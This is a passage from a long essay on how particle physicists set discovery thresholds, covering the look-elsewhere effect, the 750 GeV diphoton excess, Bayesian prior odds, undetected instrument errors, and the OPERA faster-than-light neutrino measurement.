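Physicists normally apply the five-sigma threshold to the local significance and quote the global value separately. The main argument for this practice is that the threshold already allows for wide searches, so requiring five sigma after the correction would allow for them twice. In *Higgs Discovery and the Look Elsewhere Effect*, the philosopher Richard Dawid gives the example of a search over 100 GeV with a detector that can measure mass to within 1 GeV. A fluke could appear in about 100 places, so a local probability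 of 3 in 10 million becomes a global one of about 3 in 100,000. Dawid considers that a reasonable standard for a discovery, with some room for other searches and unknown systematic errors.

A local significance is also harder to manipulate, because a team can raise its global significance by arguing for a narrower search range, but this doesn't change the local one.

The local rule is weak because it makes the same allowance for every search. A measurement of the muon's magnetism produces one number and needs no correction. Gravitational waves can arrive at any time, with many possible frequencies and durations, so a search for them has an enormous number of chances to find a fluke. Lyons calls it illogical to penalise a single measurement because other experiments search widely. Trial factors of several hundred are common, and a local significance of five sigma can then correspond to a global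 significance below four sigma.

Grosso and colleagues would therefore apply the threshold to the global significance. They propose requiring a global significance of five sigma for a discovery of new physics, but only 3.5 sigma to confirm something the Standard Model predicts, such as the production of Higgs boson pairs. They answer the charge of double counting by arguing that the threshold must still account for all the searches that one team's correction leaves out.

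That answer is persuasive, and the change would require less extra data than it might seem. With a trial factor of 12, as in the CMS search for the Higgs boson, five sigma global requires about 5.5 sigma local. Since the significance of a real signal grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, the team would need about 20% more data. With a trial factor of 100, it would need about 35% more. An experiment that is still running would face a modest delay, but one that has already shut down could lose its claim. The proposal would also make the choice of search range much more important, since it could decide whether a result counted as a discovery.

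### May theory narrow the range?

Physicists faced this question between December 2011 and July 2012. Dawid puts the combined significance of the December ATLAS and CMS excesses at close to four sigma. On a cautious estimate, a particle like the Higgs boson could have appeared in about 80 places, and correcting for this reduced the significance to about 2.8 sigma. Many physicists were still fairly sure that the particle was real, and some argued that 80 was too many.

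They argued that a Higgs boson could not have just any mass. Earlier experiments had ruled out masses below 115 GeV, and its indirect effects on other measurements indicated a mass below 141 GeV. That left about 26 places to look. By December the new data had also excluded masses above 127 GeV at 95% confidence, leaving about 12. Correcting for 12 places gave a significance of about 3.4 sigma.

Dawid calls this the "theoretician's position". The opposing "experimentalist position" is that analysts should not use a theory to strengthen the evidence for that same theory. Someone who doubted that the Higgs boson existed would have had no reason to ignore the other masses.

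The second reduction required more trust in the theory than the first. To go from 80 places to 26, a physicist only had to think the Higgs boson much more likely than some unexpected particle, without being confident that it existed. Going from 26 to 12 required that confidence, because the 127 GeV limit came from the same data as the excess. If the excess had appeared at 135 GeV, those data would not have excluded that mass.

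Dawid uses two imaginary cases to show that neither position works in every case. In one, a theory predicts a particle in a small range of masses and nothing in a range 100 times larger. Physicists search the small range and find the particle at five sigma. Later they search the large range and find nothing, as the theory predicted. If they had to correct for both ranges, the particle would no longer count as a discovery, even though the theory had passed another test. This seems absurd, and it suggests that theory should sometimes limit which ranges the correction covers.

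In the other case, physicists have no theory and search both ranges at once. They find a five-sigma excess in the small range, which is not enough for a discovery in such a wide search. Someone then invents a theory that predicts a particle only there. Dawid thinks it would be equally absurd to call the excess a discovery because of this theory, since a clever theorist can usually explain a fluke.

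A theory can justify correcting for a narrower range if physicists had good reasons to believe it before they saw the excess, as they did with the Higgs boson. ATLAS published one global significance for the full mass range and another for roughly the masses that earlier searches and indirect measurements had left open. By then the two differed by only 0.2 sigma. Theories written to explain an excess after it appears, like those that followed the 750 GeV excess of 2015, give no reason to reduce the correction.

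## The 750 GeV excess of 2015 and the theory papers that followed

In 2015 the Large Hadron Collider began colliding protons at 13 TeV (13,000 GeV), up from 8 TeV in 2012. On 15 December, ATLAS and CMS presented their first searches at the new energy for heavy particles that decay into two photons. Both teams found slightly more photon pairs than they expected at a mass of around 750 GeV. Neither result was close to the threshold for a discovery, and neither team claimed one, but theorists wrote about 500 papers over the next eight months on what a new particle at that mass might be. A larger data set then showed no sign of it.

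### What a photon-pair search measures

A photon deposits its energy in a compact shower in the detector's calorimeter. As in the bump hunts of the 1960s, analysts calculate the mass of a possible parent particle, here from the energies E₁ and E₂ of two photons and the angle θ between them:

m = √(2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ))

Two 375 GeV photons moving in opposite directions have a combined mass of 750 GeV. Most photon pairs come from ordinary collisions between quarks and gluons, and the number of these pairs falls smoothly and steeply as mass increases. ATLAS fitted a smooth function to its data and looked for bumps above it, from 200 to 2,000 GeV.

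### What ATLAS and CMS reported

*Search for resonances decaying to photon pairs* (2015) describes ATLAS's result, which was based on 3.2 inverse femtobarns of collision data. The team first looked for a narrow bump and found one with a local significance of 3.6 sigma. The fit suggested that the excess was broader than the detector's resolution could explain, so the team tried wider signals. The best fit was a particle with a width of 45 GeV, which raised the local significance to 3.9 sigma. ATLAS disclosed that it had tried the wider signals only after seeing the excess.

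CMS had 2.6 inverse femtobarns of data and saw a weaker excess at about 760 GeV. The abstract of its summary, *Search for new physics in high mass diphoton events* (2015), gave only exclusion limits and did not mention an excess. In *ATLAS and CMS high-mass diphoton resonance searches at 13 TeV*, Delmastro (2016) presented the December figures for narrow signals side by side.

Both teams published full papers in June 2016. ATLAS reported separate searches for a particle like the Higgs boson and one like the graviton, the hypothetical carrier of gravity, in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*. CMS added its 2012 data and some 2015 data recorded with its magnet off in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions*.

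| Result | Local significance | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, December 2015, narrow signal | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| ATLAS, December 2015, wide signal | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| CMS, December 2015 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| ATLAS, June 2016, Higgs-like particle | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| ATLAS, June 2016, graviton-like particle | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| CMS, June 2016, including 2012 data | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The global significances, which account for the range of masses and widths searched, are unremarkable. Background alone would produce an excess as significant as the one in the June ATLAS paper in about 1 in 56 searches, and one as significant as that in the June CMS paper in about 1 in 18.

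The excess also involved few events. In its search for a Higgs-like particle, ATLAS had 31 photon pairs between 700 and 840 GeV. In its December fit, ATLAS attributed about half the events between 700 and 800 GeV to a signal, so the excess was probably no more than about 15 events.

### Why two bumps at the same mass raised hopes

Dorigo explained the excitement in Science 2.0's *So, by now we all know it* (2016). The two teams had analysed their data independently, so matching flukes in both were much less likely than a fluke in either one. Because ATLAS had already reported an excess at 750 GeV, CMS's excess at nearly the same mass needed little correction for the look-elsewhere effect. Combining the ATLAS global significance of 2.0 sigma with the CMS local significance of 2.6 sigma by Fisher's method gives about 3.1 sigma. The theory paper *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon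 resonance at the LHC* (2015) also put the combined global significance above three sigma, and called this "strong evidence for new physics".

The excess also had an encouraging precedent. As Cosmos (2016) pointed out, the Higgs boson had first appeared as a similar blip in both detectors four years earlier, in December 2011.

But physicists had expected the Higgs boson, while nobody had predicted a particle at 750 GeV. The two experiments also agreed less well than the matching masses suggested. ATLAS's data favoured a particle with a large decay width, while CMS's favoured a narrow one. When CMS assumed a width close to the one ATLAS's data favoured, the local significance of its excess fell from 3.4 to 2.3 sigma, even with its 2012 data included.

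The 2012 data were a further difficulty. ATLAS calculated that collisions at 13 TeV would produce a 750 GeV particle 4.7 times as often as collisions at 8 TeV if gluons produced it, and 2.7 times as often if light quarks did. ATLAS had recorded more than six times as much data in 2012 as in 2015, so the older data should have contained more of these particles. The 2012 data showed an excess of only 1.9 sigma in the search for a Higgs-like particle and no excess in the search for a graviton-like particle. In the graviton-like search, the two data sets disagreed by 2.7 sigma or more for the wide signal that ATLAS tested.

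Some theorists questioned the background estimate. In *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation*, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) replaced ATLAS's smooth function with a more flexible one, which reduced the local significance from 3.9 sigma to 2. They argued that the many events at low mass almost entirely determined the original function, which fitted poorly near the bump. ATLAS had tested for this and found that its data did not require a more flexible function. In June it also compared its curve with an estimate based on simulations. The two methods gave 6.8 and 6.7 background events between 720 and 780 GeV, which makes a large error in the curve unlikely.

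The two experiments had also searched for many other things. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) puts the chance of such an excess in a single search at about 5 in a million. Physicists have run thousands of searches at the collider, and a trial factor of 10,000 raises the chance of an equally striking excess somewhere to about 5%. That factor is an illustrative guess, but it shows how even matching excesses in two experiments could be a fluke.

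### How the 2016 data removed the excess

The collider produced data much faster in 2016. By August, ATLAS had collected another 12.2 inverse femtobarns, nearly four times its 2015 sample, and CMS had collected 12.9, according to *Search for resonant production of high mass photon pairs* (2016). If the particle had existed and been produced as often as ATLAS's 2015 data suggested, it should have appeared in the new ATLAS data alone at six or seven sigma.

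The two teams announced at a conference in Chicago on 5 August that neither had seen a significant excess near 750 GeV. Gizmodo (2016) reported that the CMS paper had accidentally gone online the day before. ScienceAlert (2016) quoted CERN's conclusion that the hint "appears to be a statistical fluctuation".

ATLAS's August note, *Search for scalar diphoton resonances with 15.4 fb−1 of data* (2016), also shows how much the original result had depended on a few events. When ATLAS reprocessed its 2015 data with improved software, the local significance fell from 3.9 to 3.4 sigma, a level that chance alone produces about seven times as often. Two events caused most of the drop. Better calibration moved the mass of one photon pair from 757 to 722 GeV, and a photon in the other event no longer passed the selection.

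The rate of photon pairs from the supposed particle differed between the 2015 and 2016 ATLAS data by only 2.7 sigma, because the 2015 estimate came from so few events that it was very uncertain. A much rarer particle could still have existed, but there was no longer any reason to believe in one. In the combined data, the largest local significance between 700 and 800 GeV was 2.3 sigma. A slightly larger excess appeared at 1,600 GeV, with a global significance below one sigma.

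The new data also make a background error an unlikely explanation for the original bump. ATLAS modeled the background with the same type of smooth function in 2016. If this function had underestimated the background near 750 GeV, the excess should have returned and become more significant with more data, which would not be expected of a chance fluctuation.

### Five hundred papers in eight months

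Theorists wrote papers about the excess before the new data arrived. *Wide or Narrow* (January 2016) counted 150 within a month, and *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016) put the total at about 500 by August.

Physicists call such a rush "ambulance chasing". Backović (2016) tried to model the phenomenon in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing* while the 750 GeV rush was still going on. He assumed that the number of new papers each day follows a Poisson distribution whose average falls over time as people lose interest and run out of ideas.

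Backović tried two versions of the model. In one, the daily average eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of days since the announcement. The expected total after T days is then

N(T) = a · H(bT)

where H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, extended to values of n that are not whole numbers. This total grows ever more slowly but never stops. In the other version, interest falls exponentially and the total approaches a fixed ceiling.

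Backović fitted both versions to nine episodes, including the responses to OPERA's neutrinos and to BICEP2. Each version has only two adjustable numbers, and both followed the data fairly well. The exponential version usually fitted a complete episode better. But when he fitted each version to only the early BICEP2 papers and used it to predict the rest, the 1/t version was more accurate.

For the 750 GeV excess, Backović obtained a = 77.9 and b = 0.104 per day. With these values, the formula gives about 145 papers after 30 days, 181 after 50 days and 271 by 1 June. He predicted 304 papers by 1 September, give or take 34, assuming no significant announcement came first.

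The actual total was far higher. If the count of 500 is comparable with Backović's, about 320 papers appeared between day 50 and the August announcement, compared with the 115 or so that his formula predicted. He counted only preprints that cited the original ATLAS note, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. A likelier explanation is that interest revived in March, when both teams released new analyses of the 2015 data that still showed the excess. Backović's model cannot describe a revival because it assumes that interest only declines.

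The failed forecast is a better test of the model than the nine successful fits. Many two-parameter curves that rise quickly and then level off would fit such data, so a good fit is weak evidence about why physicists write these papers.

### Wasted effort or cheap exploration?

Theorists who followed Rosenfeld's 1968 advice would have written none of these papers, because the excess never approached five sigma. Dorigo called the episode "hype" in his Science 2.0 article and asked whether physicists would ever learn the lesson. Adam Falkowski, a theorist quoted by The Wire (2016), argued that the reaction was not disproportionate, because physicists had spent 30 years looking for a clue to a theory beyond the Standard Model and the excess might have been one.

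The theory papers required few resources by the standards of particle physics. They took up theorists' working time, but the collider would have collected the same data without them. If the particle had been real, experimenters could also have used the early papers to decide which other decays to look for in the 2016 data.

That benefit does not require 500 papers, though. *Wide or Narrow* noted that a few of the earliest papers had largely set the parameters that later ones adopted. Once those early papers were available, another model of the same dozen or so events probably added little, but it could still help its author. Backović thought theorists' motives were mostly scientific, but he also pointed to ambition, since careers depend heavily on citations and a paper on a popular topic attracts them. It can therefore make sense for each theorist to write a paper even when the field would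 be better off with far fewer.

Some of the work was useful whether or not the particle existed, because it addressed problems that will arise again with the next excess. *On the challenge of estimating diphoton backgrounds at large invariant mass* (2016) examined how the experiments estimated their backgrounds, and *Bayes-factor of the ATLAS diphoton excess* (2016) tried another way of weighing the evidence.

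The initial burst therefore seems a reasonable gamble, while most of the several hundred papers that followed are harder to justify.

### Should experiments publish hints?

It would be hard for experiments to prevent such a rush by keeping quiet about excesses below the threshold. ATLAS also used its photon pairs to set exclusion limits, and an excess weakens the limits at its own mass, so the bump near 750 GeV would have been visible in the December plot of these limits. The team could have hidden it only by withholding the limits too, which would have prevented other physicists from using the data to rule out theories or comparing the data with CMS's.

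Rumours would also have been hard to prevent with thousands of people in each collaboration. Gizmodo reported that word of the fading signal was circulating weeks before the official announcement in August. An official paper at least gives outsiders the global significance and describes the checks the team made.

Both teams were already cautious in their wording, so more caution would probably not have been a better remedy. ATLAS's December abstract gave only the global significance, "about 2 standard deviations". CMS's June abstract described a "modest excess" and stated that more data were needed. Some theorists were less careful. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) stated that both experiments had announced "the observation of a new resonance", although physicists normally reserve "observation" for five sigma.

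The discovery threshold worked for the experiments, neither of which claimed a discovery. ATLAS did not even claim "evidence", although its local significance would have allowed that under the usual three-sigma convention. This only weakly supports a threshold of five sigma instead of four, because neither experiment reached four sigma alone. However, *Wide or Narrow* combined all the data and found a local significance of about 4.0 sigma, so a four-sigma threshold would have left very little margin.

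No similar rule applied to the theorists. A theorist can write a paper alone and post it within days, without the internal review that an ATLAS or CMS result has to pass.

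## Whether a less plausible claim should need stronger evidence

Physicists trusted the excess at 750 GeV less because nobody had expected a particle there. *What Makes A Discovery* reports that even its most enthusiastic supporters gave it about a 50% chance of being real, although two experiments had seen it at nearly the same mass. Most physicists accepted the Higgs boson almost as soon as ATLAS and CMS announced it, partly because they had expected to find it. Many physicists think this difference was reasonable, and some want the discovery threshold to reflect it.

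Their argument has three premises. First, people who read about a discovery want to know how probable the new effect is, given the data. Second, that probability depends on both the data and how plausible the effect was beforehand. Third, this prior plausibility differs enormously from one search to another. If all three are true, a single threshold will be too strict for some searches or too lenient for others.

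### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The second premise follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for updating a belief when new data arrive. If H₀ is the null hypothesis and H₁ is the hypothesis that the new effect exists, then

P(H₁ | data) / P(H₀ | data) = [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₀)]

The vertical bar means "given". The last term is the prior odds, which express how probable H₁ was relative to H₀ before the data. The middle term is the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the relative probability of the hypotheses after the data.

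Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds. In an example from D'Agostini (2016), *The Waves and the Sigmas*, a Bayes factor of 100 turns even odds into odds of 100 to 1 in favor of an effect. Someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 against the effect would need a Bayes factor of 10,000 to reach the same point. Lyons (2016), in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, applies this formula to a claim that energy is not conserved. The prior odds are so low that physicists would need an enormous Bayes factor to believe the claim, or even to be willing to publish it. He calls the formula a numerical version of the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) describes as "dangerously poorly-defined" without such a calculation.

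How much doubt a result can overcome depends on its Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies the odds in favor of the new hypothesis. If the uncertainty of a measurement follows a bell curve, a formula in Cousins gives a maximum Bayes factor of e^(z²/2) for a result of z sigma. This is about 90 at three sigma, 3,000 at four and 270,000 at five. A result reaches this maximum only if the new hypothesis predicted exactly the value that the experiment measured.

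Even in this best case, reaching posterior odds of 100 to 1 takes about 3.0 sigma from even odds, 4.3 sigma from prior odds of 1 to 100, and 6.1 sigma from prior odds of one to a million. A five-sigma result would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million claim to only about 21%.

Some statisticians reject the first premise. As Lyons (2013) explains in *Bayes and Frequentism*, frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series of similar trials, so they assign no probability to the existence of the Higgs boson, which either exists or does not. But they can still accept the argument's conclusion. Cousins quotes a standard frequentist textbook that advises anyone who firmly believes a null hypothesis to demand extremely convincing evidence before giving it up.

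The third premise is easy to support. Few physicists thought it possible that top quarks were never produced singly, so the null hypothesis in the search for single top quarks had almost no prior support. Cousins also describes a search in the 1980s for a forbidden decay of the neutral kaon, an unstable particle made of two quarks. The decay would have revealed a new force, and he put the chance that such a force existed at about 1%.

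### Lyons's suggested thresholds

In 2013 Lyons proposed a different threshold for each of 14 kinds of search. He rated how surprising a discovery would be, its impact, the size of the look-elsewhere effect and the importance of systematic uncertainties. These are eight of his examples:

| Claim | Surprise | Impact | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematics | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
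| Top quarks produced singly | No | Low | No | No | 3 |
| A rare decay of the B_s meson into two muons | No | Low to medium | No | Medium | 3 |
| A discrepancy in the muon's magnetism | Yes | High | No | Yes | 4 |
| The Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Mass unknown | Medium | 5 |
| A Higgs boson with non-zero spin | Yes | High | No | Medium | 5 |
| Supersymmetry, which gives each known particle a partner | Yes | Very high | Very large | Yes | 7 |
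| Gravitational waves | No | High | Enormous | Yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | No | Yes | Above 8 |

Lyons's thresholds depend on more than plausibility. He asks for seven sigma for gravitational waves, although their existence would surprise nobody, because the look-elsewhere effect is enormous. Comparing the rare B_s decay with a Higgs boson of non-zero spin shows the effect of plausibility more clearly. Both have the same ratings for the look-elsewhere effect and systematics, but the non-zero spin would be more surprising and have more impact, and Lyons asks for two more sigma for it.

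Lyons offered these numbers to start a discussion and did not derive them from a formula. Some are questionable. For example, he suggests only four sigma for the muon's magnetism, although he rates a discrepancy there as surprising and sensitive to systematic uncertainties. With that threshold, the roughly four-sigma discrepancy of 2023 could have counted as a discovery shortly before a revised prediction largely removed it.

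### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The same number of sigma can represent substantially different strengths of evidence, which a table of thresholds also does not account for. The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox shows this, because a p-value can strongly disfavour the null hypothesis while the Bayes factor for the same data favours it. Harold Jeffreys described the problem in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957.

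Lyons illustrates the effect by adding a rival hypothesis to his counting experiment. The rival predicts ten times as many events as the null hypothesis, and the long run lasts ten times as long as the short one.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Events predicted by the null hypothesis | 1 | 10 |
| Events predicted by the rival hypothesis | 10 | 100 |
| Events recorded | 10 | 31 |
| Significance of the excess over the null prediction | 5.2 sigma | 5.3 sigma |
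| Hypothesis that makes the result more probable | Rival, by a factor of 1.2 million | Null, by a factor of 120 million |

The significance is almost the same in both runs, but the data favour opposite hypotheses. The long run's 31 events are far above ten but even further below 100. The p-value does not reflect this because it is calculated without the rival prediction.

Physicists would probably not make this mistake in practice. Cousins says they would calculate a p-value for each hypothesis. In the long run the rival hypothesis fails by about eight sigma, so they would doubt both hypotheses.

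Cousins also points out that a test between two exact predictions is not strictly an example of the paradox. The paradox arises when the null hypothesis predicts an exact value, such as zero, and the new hypothesis allows a wide range. The Bayes factor in favour of the new effect is then roughly

(σ/τ) × e^(z²/2)

where σ is the uncertainty of the measurement and τ is the width of the range. A hypothesis that could have accommodated almost any value gets less credit for the value that turned up. As data accumulate, σ shrinks, so a result that stays at five sigma becomes weaker evidence for the new effect.

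In the kaon search, the experimenters hoped to measure the probability of the decay to about 1 in 10¹², and Cousins thought that values up to about 1 in 10⁸ were worth considering. This makes σ/τ about 1 in 10,000, so a five-sigma signal would have had a Bayes factor of about 27 instead of 270,000. Such a signal would have raised his 1% belief in a new force to only about 20%. If he had considered a range 100 times narrower, the same signal would have raised it to about 96%. Cousins says the width of the range is hard to define in such searches, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

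The paradox matters only if the null hypothesis could be exactly true, or very nearly true. O'Hagan wrote that no parameter ever exactly equals its null value, in a letter to fellow statisticians about the Higgs boson that was reproduced in *Is Particle Physics Bad Science?* (2012), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog. If so, any null hypothesis would be rejected at any threshold, given enough data. That is a fair description of much social science, but Cousins argues that particle physics is different. Physicists have good reason to think, for example, that the mass of the photon is exactly zero.

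Sigma can also understate the evidence. In October 2015 the LIGO detectors recorded a possible gravitational wave with a significance of only 1.7 sigma. D'Agostini points out that the Bayes factor was about 10 billion in favour of two merging black holes over noise. For the first gravitational wave, detected a month earlier at just over five sigma, *The Waves and the Sigmas* quotes a Bayes factor of about 5 × 10¹²⁵.

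Lyons accepts that the threshold should become stricter as data accumulate, but he sees no obvious way to put this into practice. So even if physicists agreed on the prior odds, that would not be enough to determine the right number of sigma.

### The ceiling set by undetected errors

A Bayes factor of 10¹²⁵ cannot be taken literally, because the chance that someone has made a mistake is far greater than 1 in 10¹²⁵. The p-value has the same problem, because analysts usually calculate it by assuming that they have described their apparatus correctly. The possibility of mistakes limits how strong the evidence from any single experiment can be.

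Suppose an experiment reports a five-sigma effect. If the effect is real, the probability of such a report is at most 1. If the effect is not real, a report like this can still come from chance, with probability p, or from an error that nobody has detected, with probability m. The probability of the report without a real effect is therefore at least m, and the Bayes factor is at most 1/m. It follows that

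posterior odds ≤ prior odds / m

If the prior odds are one to a million and m is 1%, the posterior odds cannot exceed 1 to 10,000, however many sigma the result has. Going from five sigma to six reduces p from about 3 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, but both are negligible beside 1%. To bring this claim to even odds, physicists would have to reduce m to one in a million.

The value of m is hard to estimate. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, suggests using the share of papers that journals retract as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws in a field, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The official safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider concluded that the collider could not cause a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of an error in that assessment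 at something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

These figures describe the chance of any serious error, while m is the chance of an error that produces this particular result. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* stresses this distinction. Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong name for 1% of lottery winners, and it names someone whose chance of winning was one in a million. Readers should still believe the report, because a random misprint would be very unlikely to pick that person. Here m is about 1 in 100 million, so the posterior odds in favor of the report can reach 100 to 1.

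A measurement of neutrino speed does not have this protection. Many faults in a timing system, such as OPERA's loose cable, could make particles seem to arrive early, so a large share of the possible errors would look like faster-than-light travel.

More data from the same apparatus do not raise the ceiling, and can even weaken a claim. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated the probability of guilt when successive witnesses all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. They assumed that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability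 of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each additional identification lowers it, because unanimity is more likely in a biased line-up.

Independent measurements raise the limit on how far evidence can shift the odds. If two experiments each have a 1% chance of an error that produces the same false effect, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that both go wrong is 1 in 10,000. The odds that the claim in the neutrino example is true could then rise to 1 to 100, and a third independent experiment could make them even. But if the experiments share a clock, a calibration or a mistaken assumption, each additional one strengthens the evidence much less.

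The last entry in Lyons's table requires more than eight sigma for faster-than-light neutrinos. That threshold would give some protection if the team had underestimated its systematic uncertainties, but almost none against a fault that nobody had thought of. A very implausible claim needs stronger evidence, but beyond a certain point the extra evidence has to come from a different apparatus.

### Who would choose the prior odds?

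Reasonable people can start from different prior odds. In *Bayes and Frequentism*, Lyons imagines someone who bets on heads in five coin tosses and loses them all, which has about a 3% chance of happening with a fair coin. The loser may well suspect a trick if the opponent is a stranger, but may still trust the coin if the opponent is the village priest.

Dan Hooper, the astrophysicist who wrote *What Makes A Discovery*, thinks scientists should state their prior probabilities publicly. He does so for an unexplained glow of gamma rays from the centre of our galaxy. Relying on his memory of what he thought before anyone had seen the glow, he gives a 5.6% probability that dark matter would produce such a signal and a 10% probability that pulsars, a type of rapidly spinning dead star, would. Given that the glow exists, these figures imply a probability of about 36% that dark matter is the source.

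One of Hooper's inputs was a 40% chance that dark matter consists mainly of "thermal relics", particles left over from the hot early universe. He says he would not have objected much to 5% or 70%. Those values would change the final probability to about 7% or 50%.

Hooper replies that people with different starting points will converge as data accumulate. This works well for many measurements. Experiments at LEP measured the mass of the Z boson as 91,188 MeV with an uncertainty of 2 MeV, and no reasonable prior would noticeably change that result. Convergence is less certain about whether a new effect exists. The Bayes factor still depends on the range of values that the new hypothesis allowed, and undetected errors limit how strong the evidence from one apparatus can be, however much data it collects.

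Analysts can at least test some of their choices. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) works through a simulated search in which the background should produce one event. The analysts first state a range, here zero to ten events, that they are 95% sure contains the average size of the signal. They convert this range into a prior and check whether the data conflict with it. This method helps them set a prior for the size of a signal, but it does not settle the odds that a signal exists.

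A less ambitious solution is to use broad categories. Grosso and colleagues, for example, propose requiring five sigma for new physics and 3.5 for confirming the Standard Model. They acknowledge that this distinction is "ultimately a Bayesian one", but it only requires deciding whether accepted theory predicts the effect. Physicists would usually agree about that, even if they disagreed about whether the prior odds for supersymmetry were 1 to 10 or 1 to 1,000.

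Lowering the threshold for expected results can also lead physicists to accept false claims. Mayo's post jokingly remarks that with a little Bayesian analysis, physicists might have finished with the Higgs boson a year or more earlier. That would have worked for the Higgs, but not for the top quark in 1984, when Rubbia wrongly claimed to have found it and most physicists already expected it to exist. The prior odds have to describe the specific claim, including the particle's mass and production rate, which can be doubtful even when its existence is not.

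### Would a higher threshold shut out surprising truths?

If physicists demand more evidence for surprising results, they will take longer to accept the ones that are true. For a real effect limited by statistics, the delay is moderate. Reaching seven sigma takes about twice as much data as reaching five, and reaching eight takes about 2.6 times as much. The delay is longer if the experiment has already ended or if nobody else can afford to build a similar one.

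A more serious danger is that physicists will treat a surprising effect as impossible. In Lyons's example, someone who is completely certain of the priest's honesty will go on trusting the coin however many times it lands on tails, because prior odds of zero remain zero whatever the data. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* gives a reason not to start at zero. After n events without an exception, a simple Bayesian calculation puts the probability that the next will be an exception at about 1/(n + 2). A million ordinary events therefore justify a probability of about one in a million, which several independent measurements could overcome.

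Hooper considers it rational to be more sceptical of surprising information, and he rejects the charge that using prior odds is merely bias in favour of accepted theories. But he has noticed that some colleagues do not change their opinions when relevant data arrive, and he suspects they unconsciously adjust their priors to keep the conclusion they wanted. Writing the priors down beforehand would make this harder.

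A team can still publish a result that falls short of a higher threshold for claiming a discovery. Other physicists can then look for the effect, or for a mistake.

### What could replace a common rule?

A fixed threshold is at least the same for everyone. Junk and Lyons warn that without a common standard, credit for discoveries would go to the teams with the lowest standards. If less plausible claims needed stronger evidence, each team would have a reason to argue that its own result was unsurprising. Setting the threshold for each possible result before anyone sees the data would reduce this problem, but it would not help with effects that nobody had planned to look for.

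The current rule may also be less rigid than it seems. *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* (2026) describes five sigma as one of several requirements, along with agreement between different decay channels, methods and experiments. Cousins believes that physicists already adjust their decisions informally for plausibility and the consequences of a mistake. Physicists could therefore keep five sigma as a minimum for new physics and ask for independent confirmation when a claim is very implausible. This would preserve a common rule and address undetected errors.

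Lyons would prefer to move away from a single threshold, and in 2013 he suggested that teams could just report their local and global p-values. The difference between 4.9 and 5.0 sigma would then matter less, and the difference between five and eight would be easier to see. Readers could apply their own prior odds, so nobody would have to choose odds for the whole field. They would need more than a p-value to do this properly, but Cousins notes that they could make a rough calculation from the measured size of the effect and its uncertainty, which particle physicists normally publish. Lyons doubted that his colleagues would accept the change, because people want a yes or no answer.

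Ten years later Lyons suggested that teams should also report the significance they had expected, how robust the analysis was and how surprising the result would be. Later measurements could determine who deserved the credit. He also raised the possibility of having a group of respected physicists, such as the directors of large laboratories, decide whether a result was a discovery or needed further checks. A panel could weigh evidence that a p-value leaves out, but it would let a few people choose the prior odds. Laboratory directors would also sometimes have to judge their own experiments, so the panel would need members with no stake in the result.

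## Undetected instrument errors: the OPERA neutrino measurement

On 23 September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy and arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. The significance was six sigma. The result came from a loose fibre-optic cable, one of two faults in OPERA's timing equipment. Physicists found both faults, measured them and worked out roughly when the larger one began, which is more than they usually learn about an undetected error.

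### How OPERA timed the neutrinos

Physicists built OPERA to detect neutrinos changing from one type to another, and measuring their speed was a secondary goal. Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) traces the speed measurement to a 2007 result from the American experiment MINOS, which gave a hint of faster-than-light neutrinos at less than two sigma.

At CERN, protons struck a graphite target and produced short-lived particles that decayed into neutrinos. The neutrinos passed through 730 kilometres of the Earth's crust to Gran Sasso, where a tiny fraction interacted in the detector or in the rock just in front of it. Light would take about 2.44 milliseconds to cover that distance. A neutrino that arrived 60 nanoseconds sooner would have travelled about 25 parts in a million faster than light and would have been 18 metres ahead of it.

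OPERA could not measure the flight time of a single neutrino, because each proton pulse lasted 10,500 nanoseconds and any proton in it might have produced the detected neutrino. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, therefore compared two distributions. A sensor at CERN recorded how the intensity of each proton pulse varied over time. The team summed these records for the pulses that had produced a detected neutrino to get a curve, w(t), for the probability that a neutrino set out at each moment within a pulse.

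If neutrinos travel at the speed of light, their detection times, minus the travel time of light, should follow the same curve. If they arrive early, the whole distribution shifts by some amount δt. The team looked for the δt that gave the largest value of

L(δt) = w(t₁ + δt) × w(t₂ + δt) × … × w(tₙ + δt)

where t₁ to tₙ are the adjusted detection times. One neutrino reveals very little about δt, but with about 16,000 of them the team could line up the two distributions to within 7 nanoseconds.

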